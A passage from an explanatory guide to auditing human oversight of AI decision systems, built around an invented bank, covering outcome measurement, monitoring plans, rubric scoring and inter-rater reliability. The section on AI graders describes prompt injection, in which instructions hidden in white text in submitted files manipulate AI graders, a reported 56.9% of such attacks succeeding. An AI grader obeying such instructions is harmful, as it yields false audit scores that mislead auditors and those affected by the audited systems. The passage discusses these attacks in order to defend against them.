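which here is $-15 - 35 = -50$, or five percentage points fewer errors. The auditor learns this without knowing how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, although the total error rate of each group remains unknown. Chance matters here as well. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from just below zero to about ten points, so the bank would want several thousand applications.

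The method assumes that seeing the advice affects repayment only through the decision to approve or refuse. The assumption fails if officers respond to a low score by approving a smaller loan, which is easier to repay. The bank could also get direct evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and seeing who repays. Some of those people will end up with debts they can't afford, so the loans should be small.

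Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended or missed court. These were interim results for one simple scoring tool. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research on courts and likewise concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

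### Late outcomes and misleading proxies

A five-year loan takes five years to produce a final result, and the bank may have replaced the AI twice by then. When outcomes are slow or expensive to measure, Lee suggests judging a sample of cases or using substitute signals, such as how often people disagree with the AI or escalate a case. The bank could have its panel re-decide 200 random files a month, and it could also count missed payments in the first six months of each loan. It should group loans by month of approval. Otherwise, a rush of new loans would make the overall figures look better, because new loans have had little time to go wrong.

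A substitute measure can improve even when the outcome it stands for doesn't. For example, loan officers could reduce early missed payments by refusing every borderline applicant, without making better lending decisions.

*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a trial in Kenya that found a gap of this kind between decisions and outcomes. The trial covered more than 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Researchers randomly assigned clinicians to use a records system with or without a language model that checked their entries and displayed a green, yellow or red alert. Experienced clinicians who didn't know which records came from which group rated the AI group's notes and treatment plans significantly better.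 But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trial doesn't rule out the possibility that better plans make a difference to patients. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points in the AI's favour to 0.8 against it, which is wide when only one patient in 50 has the outcome. The university says that detecting modest effects on hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. A bank can detect effects more easily because default is more common than death in primary care, but it should still report decision quality and repayment separately.

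To avoid being misled by a substitute measure, the bank should choose it before the results arrive and later check it against the final outcome. Early missed payments would be a useful substitute if 30% of borrowers who missed one in 2022 eventually defaulted, compared with 3% of the others. If the figures were 6% and 4%, the bank should look for a different measure.

### When live results fall short of the tests

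Some systems do well in tests but disappoint in use, sometimes because people stop using them. Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* reports that, in one study, a stethoscope with AI software detected heart failure in 91% of people who had it (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 80% of those who didn't (specificity). The TRICORDER trial later covered 205 UK general practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients, comparing practices that received the device with those that didn't. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, from the research centre that supported the trial, reports no significant increase in heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because too many doctors didn't use the device consistently. It added steps to the appointment and fitted badly with their records software. After 12 months,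 70% of the practices that received the device had stopped using it or used it rarely, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*.

Doctors found nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure among patients they examined with the device as among patients they didn't. That comparison is much weaker, because doctors chose whom to examine and probably chose people with symptoms. Likewise, if the bank's officers open the AI's advice only for certain files, an auditor would learn little about the advice by comparing those files with the rest. The fair comparison is between everyone who had access to the advice and everyone who didn't.

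Digital Health also reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. This is compatible with the earlier test. If 100 of every 1,000 patients examined have heart failure, the device will flag 91 of them and also 180 of the 900 who don't, so 66% of its alarms will be false. A provider's test report can therefore be accurate and still mislead a deployer that doesn't redo this calculation for its own population.

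Amsterdam wanted Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, to reduce the number of investigations, increase the share that were justified, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a journalistic analysis by Lighthouse Reports, used results supplied by the city. In a first test on real applications, without consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. After the city reweighted the training data, most of that gap disappeared.

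Then the city used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, while the share that found a problem barely changed. The city shelved the model that November.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would have been easy to fix. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. It is harder to explain why the bias reversed. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation, so the model may have partly learned the habits of earlier caseworkers.

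The city had promised on the Dutch government's Algorithm Register to determine after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its residents. But the model had completely replaced the old process, so the city had no current results from the old process to compare it with. If caseworkers had kept screening a random fifth of the applications without the model, the city could have made that comparison.

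### Changes in the applicants, the AI and the officers

The bank's 85% figure can go out of date. A recession may bring in applicants unlike those in the test files, the software company may update the model, and officers may come to use the advice differently. To guard against this, the bank can repeat the measurement at fixed intervals and decide beforehand how large a drop calls for action.

Normal variation limits how soon the bank can notice a problem. With 200 panel files a month, a true accuracy of 85% will produce monthly figures from about 80% to 90%. Combining three months gives 600 files and narrows the range to about 82% to 88%. A sensible rule would be to investigate any quarter below 82%, but to check at once after an update to the AI.

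Changes in the officers' behaviour are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the advice. They define four effects, which the table illustrates with invented accuracy figures.

| Effect | Officers compared | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Those seeing advice for the first time, and those who have never had it | 85% − 78% = +7 |
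| Habituation | Those who have always had advice, and those seeing it for the first time | 82% − 85% = −3 |
| Global | Those who have always had advice, and those who have never had it | 82% − 78% = +4 |
| Skilling | Those who have just lost advice after long use, and those who have never had it | 75% − 78% = −3 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A short trial at this bank would have shown the seven-point gain but not the three points that officers later lost, or the decline in their own skill. The bank would discover that decline only when the AI was unavailable.

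This complicates the earlier remedy of hiding the advice on random files. Officers who see advice on most files may decide differently on the rest, so those files don't show how officers would perform if they had never used the AI. The Wisconsin trial also randomised by case. An earlier analysis of that trial found no sign of carry-over between cases, though Wang and Baiocchi note that its test may have been too weak to detect any.

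One proposal is to randomly assign people to four groups. One group always has the AI's advice, one never does, one starts receiving it at staggered times, and one stops at staggered times. A bank with hundreds of officers could do this for six months, provided the software company didn't update the AI during that time. A bank with 30 officers can't measure all four effects precisely, but it can have a few officers at a time work without advice for a month and check whether unaided performance declines from year to year.

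### Small groups

An overall accuracy of 85% can hide poor results for one group. NIST recommends breaking results down by characteristics such as age, ethnicity, disability and region. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 files belong to recent immigrants, and the final decision was right on 30 of them (75%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 86%, so the auditor can't rule out that decisions are as accurate for this group as for everyone else.

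The best remedy is to sample more heavily from the group. If the panel re-decides 400 files from recent immigrants and finds the same 75%, the interval narrows to about 71% to 79%, which is clearly below 85%. The auditor then has to weight these files down to the group's real share of applicants when calculating the bank's overall accuracy. If the bank doesn't have 400 such files, it can combine several years, or the software company can combine results from several banks with similar screens and rules. Until then, the auditor records the result as "undecided" rather than as a pass.

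The auditor should choose the list of groups in advance and check all of them after any correction. When Amsterdam reweighted its data to reduce the gap by nationality, the gap grew between parents who cared for children full-time and other applicants.

### The monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for monitoring its performance after it goes on the market. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their systems too, whereas the United States has no general requirement for deployers to do so. They compare AI with aviation and medicines, where reporting after approval is long established. A rubric can require a monitoring plan before these duties apply.

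Neither company can carry out the plan alone. The software company doesn't see the officers' first decisions or the borrowers' repayments, and the bank doesn't see whether other banks have the same problem. The rubric should therefore require a joint plan and a contract that settles which data each side sends to the other. A plan for the invented bank might look like this, with limits that are also invented:

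| What the bank measures | Source | How often | Limit that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | Panel decisions on 200 random files a month, including refusals | Quarterly | Below 82% |
| Changed-to-wrong | The same files and the officers' first decisions | Quarterly | Above 8% |
| Early missed payments | Loan records, by month of approval | Monthly | A quarter above the same month last year |
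| Mix of applicants | Applications, compared with the provider's test data | Monthly | Any group's share doubles |
| Accuracy for each listed group | 400 panel files per group | Yearly | Whole interval below the bank's overall figure |
| Officers' accuracy without advice | Officers working a month without the AI | Yearly | Down three points or more |

Each limit needs a named person and a specific action. For example, if team accuracy falls below 82%, the analyst might have five working days to use the separate accuracy figures to find out whether the AI or the officers got worse. If the AI got worse, the bank could return to its previous version or stop showing recommendations while the software company investigates. Gaube and colleagues include changes to the task and the organisation among the possible interventions, so the bank may also decide to give officers more time per file.

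The plan should also include a record of performance from before the AI was introduced. NIST recommends documenting how results compare before and after deployment, which the bank can't do if nobody measured the officers' performance beforehand. If the system is already running, the closest substitutes are old files and officers who work without AI advice.

An auditor can test the plan by applying its limits to the bank's figures for the past two years and listing every date on which a figure crossed a limit. The audit question is "What did the named person do each time?", and the evidence is a dated record of the action. The bank fails if any crossing has no record, or if the bank raised the limit afterwards without giving a reason.

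## Scoring the answers and testing the rubric itself

The answers to an auditor's questions come in many forms, such as a catch rate, a missing contract or a dated record of what an analyst did. To compare them, the auditor scores each one. The bank may then ask whether another auditor would give the same scores, and whether a higher score would mean better lending.

### Writing the anchors

An anchor should let an auditor choose between neighbouring scores without guessing what its writer meant. Anchors such as "1: weak oversight, 2: adequate oversight" leave the whole decision to the auditor. The anchors below are for one oversight criterion, which is that officers override most of the AI's wrong recommendations without rejecting much of its good advice. The evidence is the reasons officers typed and a seeded-error test from the past 12 months with at least 100 wrong recommendations per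 branch. All thresholds are invented.

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | Some officers need another person's approval to override, or the bank has no valid test results |
| 1 | Every officer can override alone, but at one or more branches officers override half or fewer of the wrong recommendations, or more than 10% of the right ones |
| 2 | At every branch, officers override more than half of the wrong recommendations and at most 10% of the right ones |
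| 3 | The bank meets level 2 in two tests running, the second with new types of error, and the typed reasons name the planted error in at least 80% of correct overrides |

North alone would earn a 2 because its officers overrode 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and 20 of 900 right ones. But South's officers overrode only 10 of 100 wrong recommendations, so the bank gets a 1.

The rule for undecided results also applies to anchors. North's 95% confidence interval runs from just over 50% to 69%, so it narrowly clears the limit.

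Missing evidence is harder to score. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) rate the security of open-source AI projects from 0 to 3 and give a safeguard 0 if the project's public files contain no sign of it. They acknowledge this may overstate the risk, because organisations keep much of their evidence elsewhere. A 0 is fairer at the bank, where the auditor has asked for the test results in writing. The report should still mark it "0, no evidence", because a bank that never ran the test needs a different remedy from one whose officers can't override.

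Even careful anchors turn out to be ambiguous in use. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two coders scored AI benchmarks on eight dimensions from 0 to 2. A pilot on two benchmarks exposed two unclear anchors, which the researchers tightened before the coders scored the rest. The same coders later scored 180 AI conversations, including one in which the AI announced that it would work in three steps and then did all three at once. One coder scored it 2 on proposing a plan and getting the user's confirmation, and the other scored it 1. They settled on 1 after agreeing that "confirm" requires the AI to stop and wait for the user.

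The coders also had to record a quotation from the source for every benchmark score above 0. The bank's auditor could similarly record log extracts and test results to support each score. When two auditors disagree, they can then compare the evidence they recorded.

A scale with fewer levels is easier to apply consistently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading law exams, finds that graders agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales, though partly because coarse labels discard information. A pass-fail version of the criterion above would fail both a bank whose officers need permission to override and one whose officers can override freely but catch only 45% of the errors. Four levels are worth the extra work for that criterion, but not for one such as whether the bank keeps a decision log.

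### Averages and minimum requirements

Suppose another invented bank gets these scores:

| Principle | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 3 |
| Oversight capability | 0 |
| User experience | 3 |
| Real-world performance | 2 |
| Average | 2.0 |

An average of 2.0 is 67% of the maximum, so the bank passes if the pass mark is 60%. Yet it scored 0 on oversight because nobody there can stop the system. Its excellent documents and screens raised the average, but they won't help an applicant whom the AI wrongly refuses.

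Giving oversight more weight doesn't reliably solve the problem. With double weight, the average falls to 1.6, or 53%, and the bank fails. But if it raised real-world performance from 2 to 3, it would reach exactly 60% and pass again, still with no way to stop the AI. (An average also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which nothing in the anchors guarantees.)

The same difficulty arises in exam grading. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI grader, using the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three AI-written legal judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends defining such errors and their effect on the grade in advance, though nobody tested whether this would have corrected the AI's marks.

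The opposite extreme is to let the lowest score determine the total. When Huang and colleagues tried this on five projects, every project received the worst possible total, 324. The totals did not change when the researchers raised up to eight safeguards per project to the top score, because some other safeguard was still missing. Under such a rule, fixing one fault at a time would not improve a bank's score.

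Their normal rule is a compromise. It divides safeguards into mandatory ones, where the weakest counts, and alternatives, where the strongest counts:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\min_{c \in A} s_c,\ \max_{c \in B} s_c\right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of mandatory safeguards, $B$ is the set of alternatives and $s_c$ is the score of each. Suppose the bank scores 2 and 3 on two mandatory oversight criteria. It has two ways to take the AI out of use: a central switch, which works and scores 3, and a switch at each branch, which doesn't work and scores 0. Only one method has to work, so the 0 doesn't lower the bank's overall score, which is 2.

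For the whole rubric, a sensible pass rule would require at least a 2 on each of a few critical criteria and an average of at least 60% on the rest. A criterion should count as critical only if nothing else can make up for failing it, as with the ability to override and to stop the AI. Huang and colleagues suggest trying a rule on a few typical systems and loosening it if nearly all of them come out at the worst level, a check that would also suit the critical criteria.

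### Criteria that don't apply

A bank that fails five of 12 criteria has failed 42% of them. If four of the 12 don't apply to its system, it has failed five of the remaining eight, or 63%. Under a rule that a bank may fail no more than half the criteria, it would pass by the first calculation and fail by the second.

The second calculation is usually fairer, because a criterion that doesn't apply isn't evidence of quality. However, it gives the bank a reason to argue about which criteria apply. If the bank persuades the auditor that two of its five failures concern features the system doesn't have, and that the other ten criteria apply, its failure rate drops from 42% to 30% without any change to the system.

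Dividing by the number of applicable criteria can also reward a system for being simple. Nagl gives the example of an exam in which question A carries four points and question B six, but a candidate who gives a defensible "no" to A never reaches B. Marking out of ten penalizes this candidate for a legitimate answer, while marking out of four lets a much shorter answer earn full marks. Arithmetic alone cannot resolve this, so the examiner has to decide beforehand what counts as an equal performance.

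*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) graded the validity of data analyses on four items and divided each total by the points available on the items that applied. It left out three analyses that had produced nothing to assess and for which at least three items didn't apply. A rubric for banks could similarly give no percentage unless, say, two-thirds of the criteria apply. The auditor should decide which criteria don't apply, and record a reason for each, before collecting any evidence. The audit report should then give the counts, such as "Failed 5, passed 3, not applicable 4."

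### Displaying the result

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes showing audit results in a one-page picture, which keeps detail that a single number would hide. The picture has four quarters, for the data, the model, the code and the whole system, and four concentric circles, for development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. Each of the benchmark's 56 criteria appears as an arc on one of the circles, coloured from red for the worst result to green for the best.

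A reader can see at once whether the faults are concentrated in one place, such as the data. But human oversight is only one of 56 arcs, so a system that nobody oversees could have an almost entirely green card. The bank's card should put the critical criteria in the centre, make them larger, and use grey for "not applicable" and another colour for "undecided". Gursoy and Kakadiaris leave the standards for scoring each criterion to future work, so an auditor must get the results from somewhere else and use the card to present them.

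### Measuring agreement between auditors

Inter-rater reliability is how far independent auditors give the same score to the same evidence. Suppose two auditors each apply 60 pass-fail criteria to the bank without seeing the other's results:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| A fails | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 45 | 15 | 60 |

They agree on 48 of the 60 criteria, or 80%. But two people who pass most things will often agree by luck. If A and B had handed out the same numbers of passes at random, they would have agreed on about 64% of the criteria:

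$$p_e = \frac{47}{60}\cdot\frac{45}{60} + \frac{13}{60}\cdot\frac{15}{60} \approx 0.642$$

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.642}{1 - 0.642} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.44 is "moderate", but the table may still alarm the bank. There were 20 criteria on which at least one auditor failed the bank, and the auditors agreed on only eight of them, so the bank's list of faults would depend heavily on which auditor it hired.

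Kappa is hard to compare between audits because it depends on how many criteria the system passes. If the auditors had agreed on 48 passes and no failures, with the other 12 criteria split as before, they would still have agreed on 80% of the criteria, but kappa would have been −0.11. With 24 shared passes and 24 shared failures, it would have been 0.60. It is therefore best to test a rubric on a mixture of good and bad systems.

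A single kappa for a whole rubric can also hide a weak criterion. Vishwarupe and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85 across all 88 benchmark scores, but only 0.58 on whether a benchmark tests how the AI handles unclear requests. On another criterion, both coders gave every benchmark a 0, so kappa is undefined despite their complete agreement. An auditor testing a rubric should publish the raw agreement and kappa for each criterion.

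Auditors can do none of this if they keep only their joint result. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel rated AI products on nine dimensions, but the researchers kept only the averages and couldn't calculate reliability afterwards. They also warn of a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression drives the scores on every dimension. An auditor who gives the bank a 2 on nearly everything may have recorded one general impression 60 times instead of judging each item separately.

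### When auditors read the same evidence differently

On a scale from 0 to 3, a disagreement between 1 and 2 is less serious than one between 0 and 3. *Weighted kappa* takes this into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one auditor gives score $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share that chance would produce. The penalty $w_{ij}$ is $|i-j|$ for linear weights and $(i-j)^2$ for quadratic weights.

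Huang and colleagues had two assessors score 15 safeguards in each of two projects, using the same permitted files.

| Measure of agreement on 30 pairs of scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same score | 60% |
| Within one level | 96.7% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.41 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.58 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.73 |

Anyone who wants a rubric to look reliable can quote the quadratic figure, so the rubric's designer should choose the weights before seeing the data. Agreement within one level is also less impressive on a short scale. Given how often each assessor used each score, their scores would have been within one level on 68% of the pairs by chance. A gap of one level matters if it crosses a pass mark. With a pass mark of 2, the assessors would have reached opposite verdicts on five of the 30 safeguards.

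The assessors disagreed mainly where a document described a safeguard but no separate file proved that it was in place. Their largest gap, 0 against 2, was on vulnerability scanning. Huang and colleagues explain that a project's documents can describe such scans even though nothing forces them to run. Similarly, the bank might have a manual that requires officers to check every debt figure but no record of whether they do. Adding one sentence to the anchors would settle most such cases: "A written policy without records of its use scores no more than 1."

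Huang and colleagues interpret the small gaps as a sign that the assessors weren't systematically reading the rubric in different ways, but the individual scores give some reason to doubt this. The second assessor scored both projects one level higher than the first did on plans for responding to incidents, and one level lower on checksums for released models. Two pairs are very little evidence, but this is the pattern to expect if each assessor consistently read the anchor in a different way.

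After comparing scores, the assessors reexamined the evidence together and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous. This is a good way to reach a final result, but it doesn't make the rubric more reliable. Any reliability figure should come from the scores assigned before the discussion.

### When experts disagree on principle

Better evidence and longer training don't always make experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions to rate 360 AI-generated replies to invented messages about mental health. Before rating, they practised together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session.

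The study mainly measured reliability by the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on the eight scales, and the researchers treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Raters disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention disorders, although the rules of safe practice might seem clearer for suicide.

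The lowest figure was for whether the AI made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this scale, and explained in a later interview that a high score required the AI to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both applied a clear standard consistently, and the first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4.

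Averaging several graders works well when their errors are random. If one grader's reliability is $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ graders is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96, as the formula predicts. The psychiatrists' averages would also become more stable with more raters. But Jafari and colleagues object that an average of two opposed standards represents neither. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 2 and another gives it a 4, the average is 3, a score neither would defend.

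They are also sceptical of making experts discuss each case until they agree, because someone would have to give up a defensible view. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, reporting scores by approach, and giving extra human attention to cases where the experts disagree.

An audit needs a verdict, so its rubric has to go further. Whoever owns the rubric can decide whether an explicit reminder is necessary and write the decision into the anchor. The psychiatrists would then probably agree much more often about the score, even if one of them still thought the standard was wrong. This moves the dispute from the auditors to the people who write the standard. (The study is small, and each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so it can't show how consistently they would have repeated their own scores.)

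The bank has a similar problem with the expert panels that supply the right answers for its tests. One senior lender may refuse anyone who would struggle after a rise in interest rates, while another thinks it wrong to deny them credit. If they disagree on 80 of 1,000 files, the bank's measured accuracy depends on whose view the auditor adopts. The bank should write a lending standard for the panel to apply. If it can't, the auditor should calculate the results under both views and report any verdict that differs between them.

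### AI graders

An AI can apply a rubric to thousands of pages, but the evidence on its reliability is mixed. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) reports that two AI graders agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, although one AI refused to score 12 of the answers. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), two AI graders applied the same 0–4 rubric to thousands of answers. Their agreement was worse than chance on two of eight qualities, including the seemingly easy one of how much technical detail an answer contained.

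AI graders' mistakes may also fall on the criteria that require the most judgement. Ma and colleagues had an AI propose 160 scores for data analyses, which human experts then checked. The experts corrected only 15, mostly on the validity of the analyst's model, where the AI sometimes missed a hidden flaw that made useless predictions look accurate. The experts saw the AI's score before they decided, so they may have missed some errors.

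An audited organisation also has a motive to deceive the grader. Nagl cites a test of AI graders with rubrics in which 56.9% of attacks using instructions hidden in an answer succeeded. A software company could hide such an instruction in white text in a 400-page file. Before relying on an AI grader, the auditor should check that it gives no credit to an empty file, a file that only repeats the rubric's wording, or a file with hidden instructions. Even if it passes, the human auditor should score first and then use the AI to flag differences worth a second look. Ordinary software should add up the points, because language models make arithmetic mistakes.

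### What the 2023 pilot measured

Mantri and Sasikumar, who proposed the four principles, ran mock audits of their two cases and asked experts for their views. They report these case-study results:

| | AI for loan officers | AI for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Lack of transparency (58% of criteria missed), inability to monitor impacts (67%), improper influence on human judgement (83%) | Limited functionality (70% of criteria not applicable), no real-world accuracy data (83%), over-reliance (92%), no user feedback (75%) |
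| Suggested oversight, with its relevance | Documentation (92%), impact monitoring (100%), explanation mandates (75%), user feedback (67%) | Wider functionality tests (67%), monitoring of real use (92%), physician responsibility (100%), user feedback (83%) |

Mantri and Sasikumar don't explain what most of these are percentages of. Fourteen of the 15 figures are twelfths rounded to the nearest percent, such as 58% (seven out of 12) and 67% (eight out of 12). Only 70% doesn't fit. Just 13 of the whole percentages from 0 to 100 are rounded twelfths, so coincidence is very unlikely. The auditors probably used a list of 12 items, though 12 raters would produce the same pattern.

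If the auditors used a single list of 12 criteria, the diagnosis results are hard to understand. About 70% of the criteria didn't apply, which would leave only three or four, and no number of failures among three or four gives 83% or 92%. The auditors may have counted inapplicable criteria as failures, or used a separate list for each risk. A reader can't tell whether the diagnostic AI was dangerous or the rubric just didn't suit it.

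Ten experts then rated the framework on a five-point scale:

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.8 |
| Reliability | 3.4 |
| Validity | 3.6 |

The paper also reports that experts felt the framework identified most major risks (72%) and gave helpful guidance (64%), but that some criteria needed clarification (53%) and the recommendations needed stronger empirical grounding (61%). These figures can't be shares of ten experts, which would be multiples of 10%. They might be average ratings converted to percentages, but the paper doesn't describe such a calculation. It also reports an average rating of 3.84 for identifying key risks. Ten whole-number ratings can average 3.8 or 3.9 but not 3.84, so either the scale allowed fractions, the number of experts was different, or the figure is wrong.

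The 3.4 for reliability is more misleading than any of these because it reflects the opinion of experts who read the framework and thought it looked moderately repeatable. To measure reliability, two people would have had to audit the same system separately and compare their scores, and the paper reports no such comparison. The validity rating is also an opinion. A further survey of 20 regulators and policymakers produced comments, including that they were "interested to see how it holds up in practice", but no measurements.

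The paper also gives no figures to support the abstract's claim that people and AI together are more accurate and more trusted by users than either alone. The pilot is therefore evidence that some experts found the idea promising and wanted clearer criteria, but not evidence of how well the rubric works.

A better, inexpensive pilot could have two auditors score the same three banks on 20 criteria. This would give 60 pairs of scores and probably reveal the worst anchors within a few weeks.

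### Whether high scores mean less harm

Auditors can agree closely on scores that don't measure anything important. If they scored banks by the length of their manuals, for example, kappa would be close to 1. Validity is how far a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure, and researchers who design rubrics have seldom tested it against results. Gursoy and Kakadiaris asked an advisory board whether their criteria were essential and complete. This can reveal a missing topic, but not whether a system with a greener card is safer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which applies a rubric to research papers, leaves open whether higher scores predict better outcomes. In the Scorecard Table experiments, a version of the software with a much higher rubric score didn't lead to significantly better decisions.

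The easiest way to test the rubric is to apply it to systems whose quality is already known. If the rubric is valid, North should score well above South, because North's officers improve on the AI's results and South's make them worse. The designer can also invent a bank with perfect paperwork and no working override, and have auditors score its file. If this bank passes, the rubric needs different criteria or a stricter pass rule.

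A harder test is whether the scores predict harmful errors. Suppose 40 banks use the software company's AI, and auditors score each one. A year later, a panel that doesn't know the scores re-decides 300 random applications from each bank and counts the bank's wrongful refusals and bad loans. If the rubric is valid, banks with higher scores should have made fewer of these errors.

This study would probably be too small. A correlation of −0.3 between score and errors would be worth knowing, but with 40 banks its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.56 to just above zero. The error rates would also be imprecise. If a bank's true rate is 15%, a sample of 300 files could easily give anything from 11% to 19%, and this noise would make a real relationship look weaker. Several software companies would have to combine their data, or the study would have to run for several years.

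The choice of outcome matters as much as the number of banks. Complaints are easy to count, but a bank that explains its decisions well and has a simple appeal form may receive more of them. The rubric also includes measures of real-world performance, so if a bank's score includes this year's error rate, the score will predict next year's error rate quite well even if the other three principles are worthless. The researchers should therefore test each principle's score separately. If oversight scores predict errors and transparency scores don't, oversight should count for more in a verdict about errors, though transparency may still help applicants appeal.

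Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that improving the score prevents harm, because large banks may have both better documents and more experienced officers. To separate these effects, the company could randomly choose 20 of the 40 banks to receive their audit results immediately and give the rest theirs after a year. If errors fell faster in the first group, the audits probably caused the difference.

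### How organisations work towards the score

Once a score affects a bank's contracts or its managers' bonuses, people will look for the easiest way to raise it. Sometimes this leads to the change the rubric's designer wants. For example, a bank that lets officers override without approval to move from 0 to 1 has really improved. The incentive becomes a problem when raising the score is easier than fixing the flaw it is meant to detect.

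| What the bank might do | Why its score rises | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Train officers on the errors from the last test | They recognise those errors | Add new types of error and report them separately |
| Tell officers to override more often | They catch more errors by chance | Limit overrides of right recommendations |
| Give the test to its best officers | They are not typical | Draw names at random from the staff list |
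| Write missing policies a week before the audit | The documents exist | Require three months of records of their use |
| Argue that awkward criteria don't apply | The failures disappear | Fix the list before collecting evidence |

Suppose officers caught 40% of the planted errors last year and 80% this year. The auditor splits this year's result by type and finds that they caught 90% of errors like last year's but 35% of new types. The officers have learned the test, though the training still has some value if errors like last year's are common in real files. Nagl raises the same worry about law students, who may use feedback from a rubric to learn the rubric instead of the law.

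Keeping the whole rubric secret would prevent some of this, but a bank can't prepare for a standard it has never seen, and applicants can't challenge it. It is better to publish the criteria, anchors and pass rule, and to keep the test files secret and change them every time. If an AI helps with scoring, the auditor should also change it from time to time. Nagl reports that in his earlier work, prompts optimised to score well with one strict AI grader became too closely fitted to that grader's preferences.

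The auditor has to change the rubric as well when a loophole appears. Nagl recommends fixing a grading rubric before use, recording every correction as a new version, and regrading all earlier work it affects. An auditor who tightens an anchor halfway through a round of audits should likewise rescore the banks that already passed. Otherwise, a bank audited in March and one audited in June could get the same score for different performance.

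Leaving one or two measures out of the score also helps. The auditor could check how often officers open the bank statement before they accept a refusal, without setting a target for it. If the catch rate in tests rises from 40% to 80% over two years but officers open the statement no more often, the auditor should suspect that the officers have become better at tests and not at lending.

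## Carrying out the audit: access, evidence and independence

Even a well-written rubric gives misleading scores if the bank chooses which files the auditor sees, or if the auditor needs the bank's goodwill to win next year's contract. An audit therefore needs rules for how the auditor works as well as criteria for judging the system.

### The steps in order

| Step | Main choice | Usual failure |
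|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope and version | Which decisions, branches, model, cut-off and screen to cover | The bank leaves out its riskiest use, or the AI changes halfway through |
| 2. Publish criteria and pass marks | How strict to make each mark | The auditor sets the marks after seeing results |
| 3. Obtain access | Which records, systems and people the auditor may see | The bank agrees but the software company refuses |
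| 4. Sample cases | Purely random files, or extra files from small groups | The bank picks the files |
| 5. Interview overseers | Whom to ask, and who else is in the room | Managers choose the officers or sit in |
| 6. Test | Announced tests, planted files or both | Time runs out, and the auditor accepts the provider's figures |
| 7. Let the organisation respond | What it may correct | The two sides negotiate the verdict |
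| 8. Report | What to publish and what to keep confidential | The bank publishes only a favourable summary |
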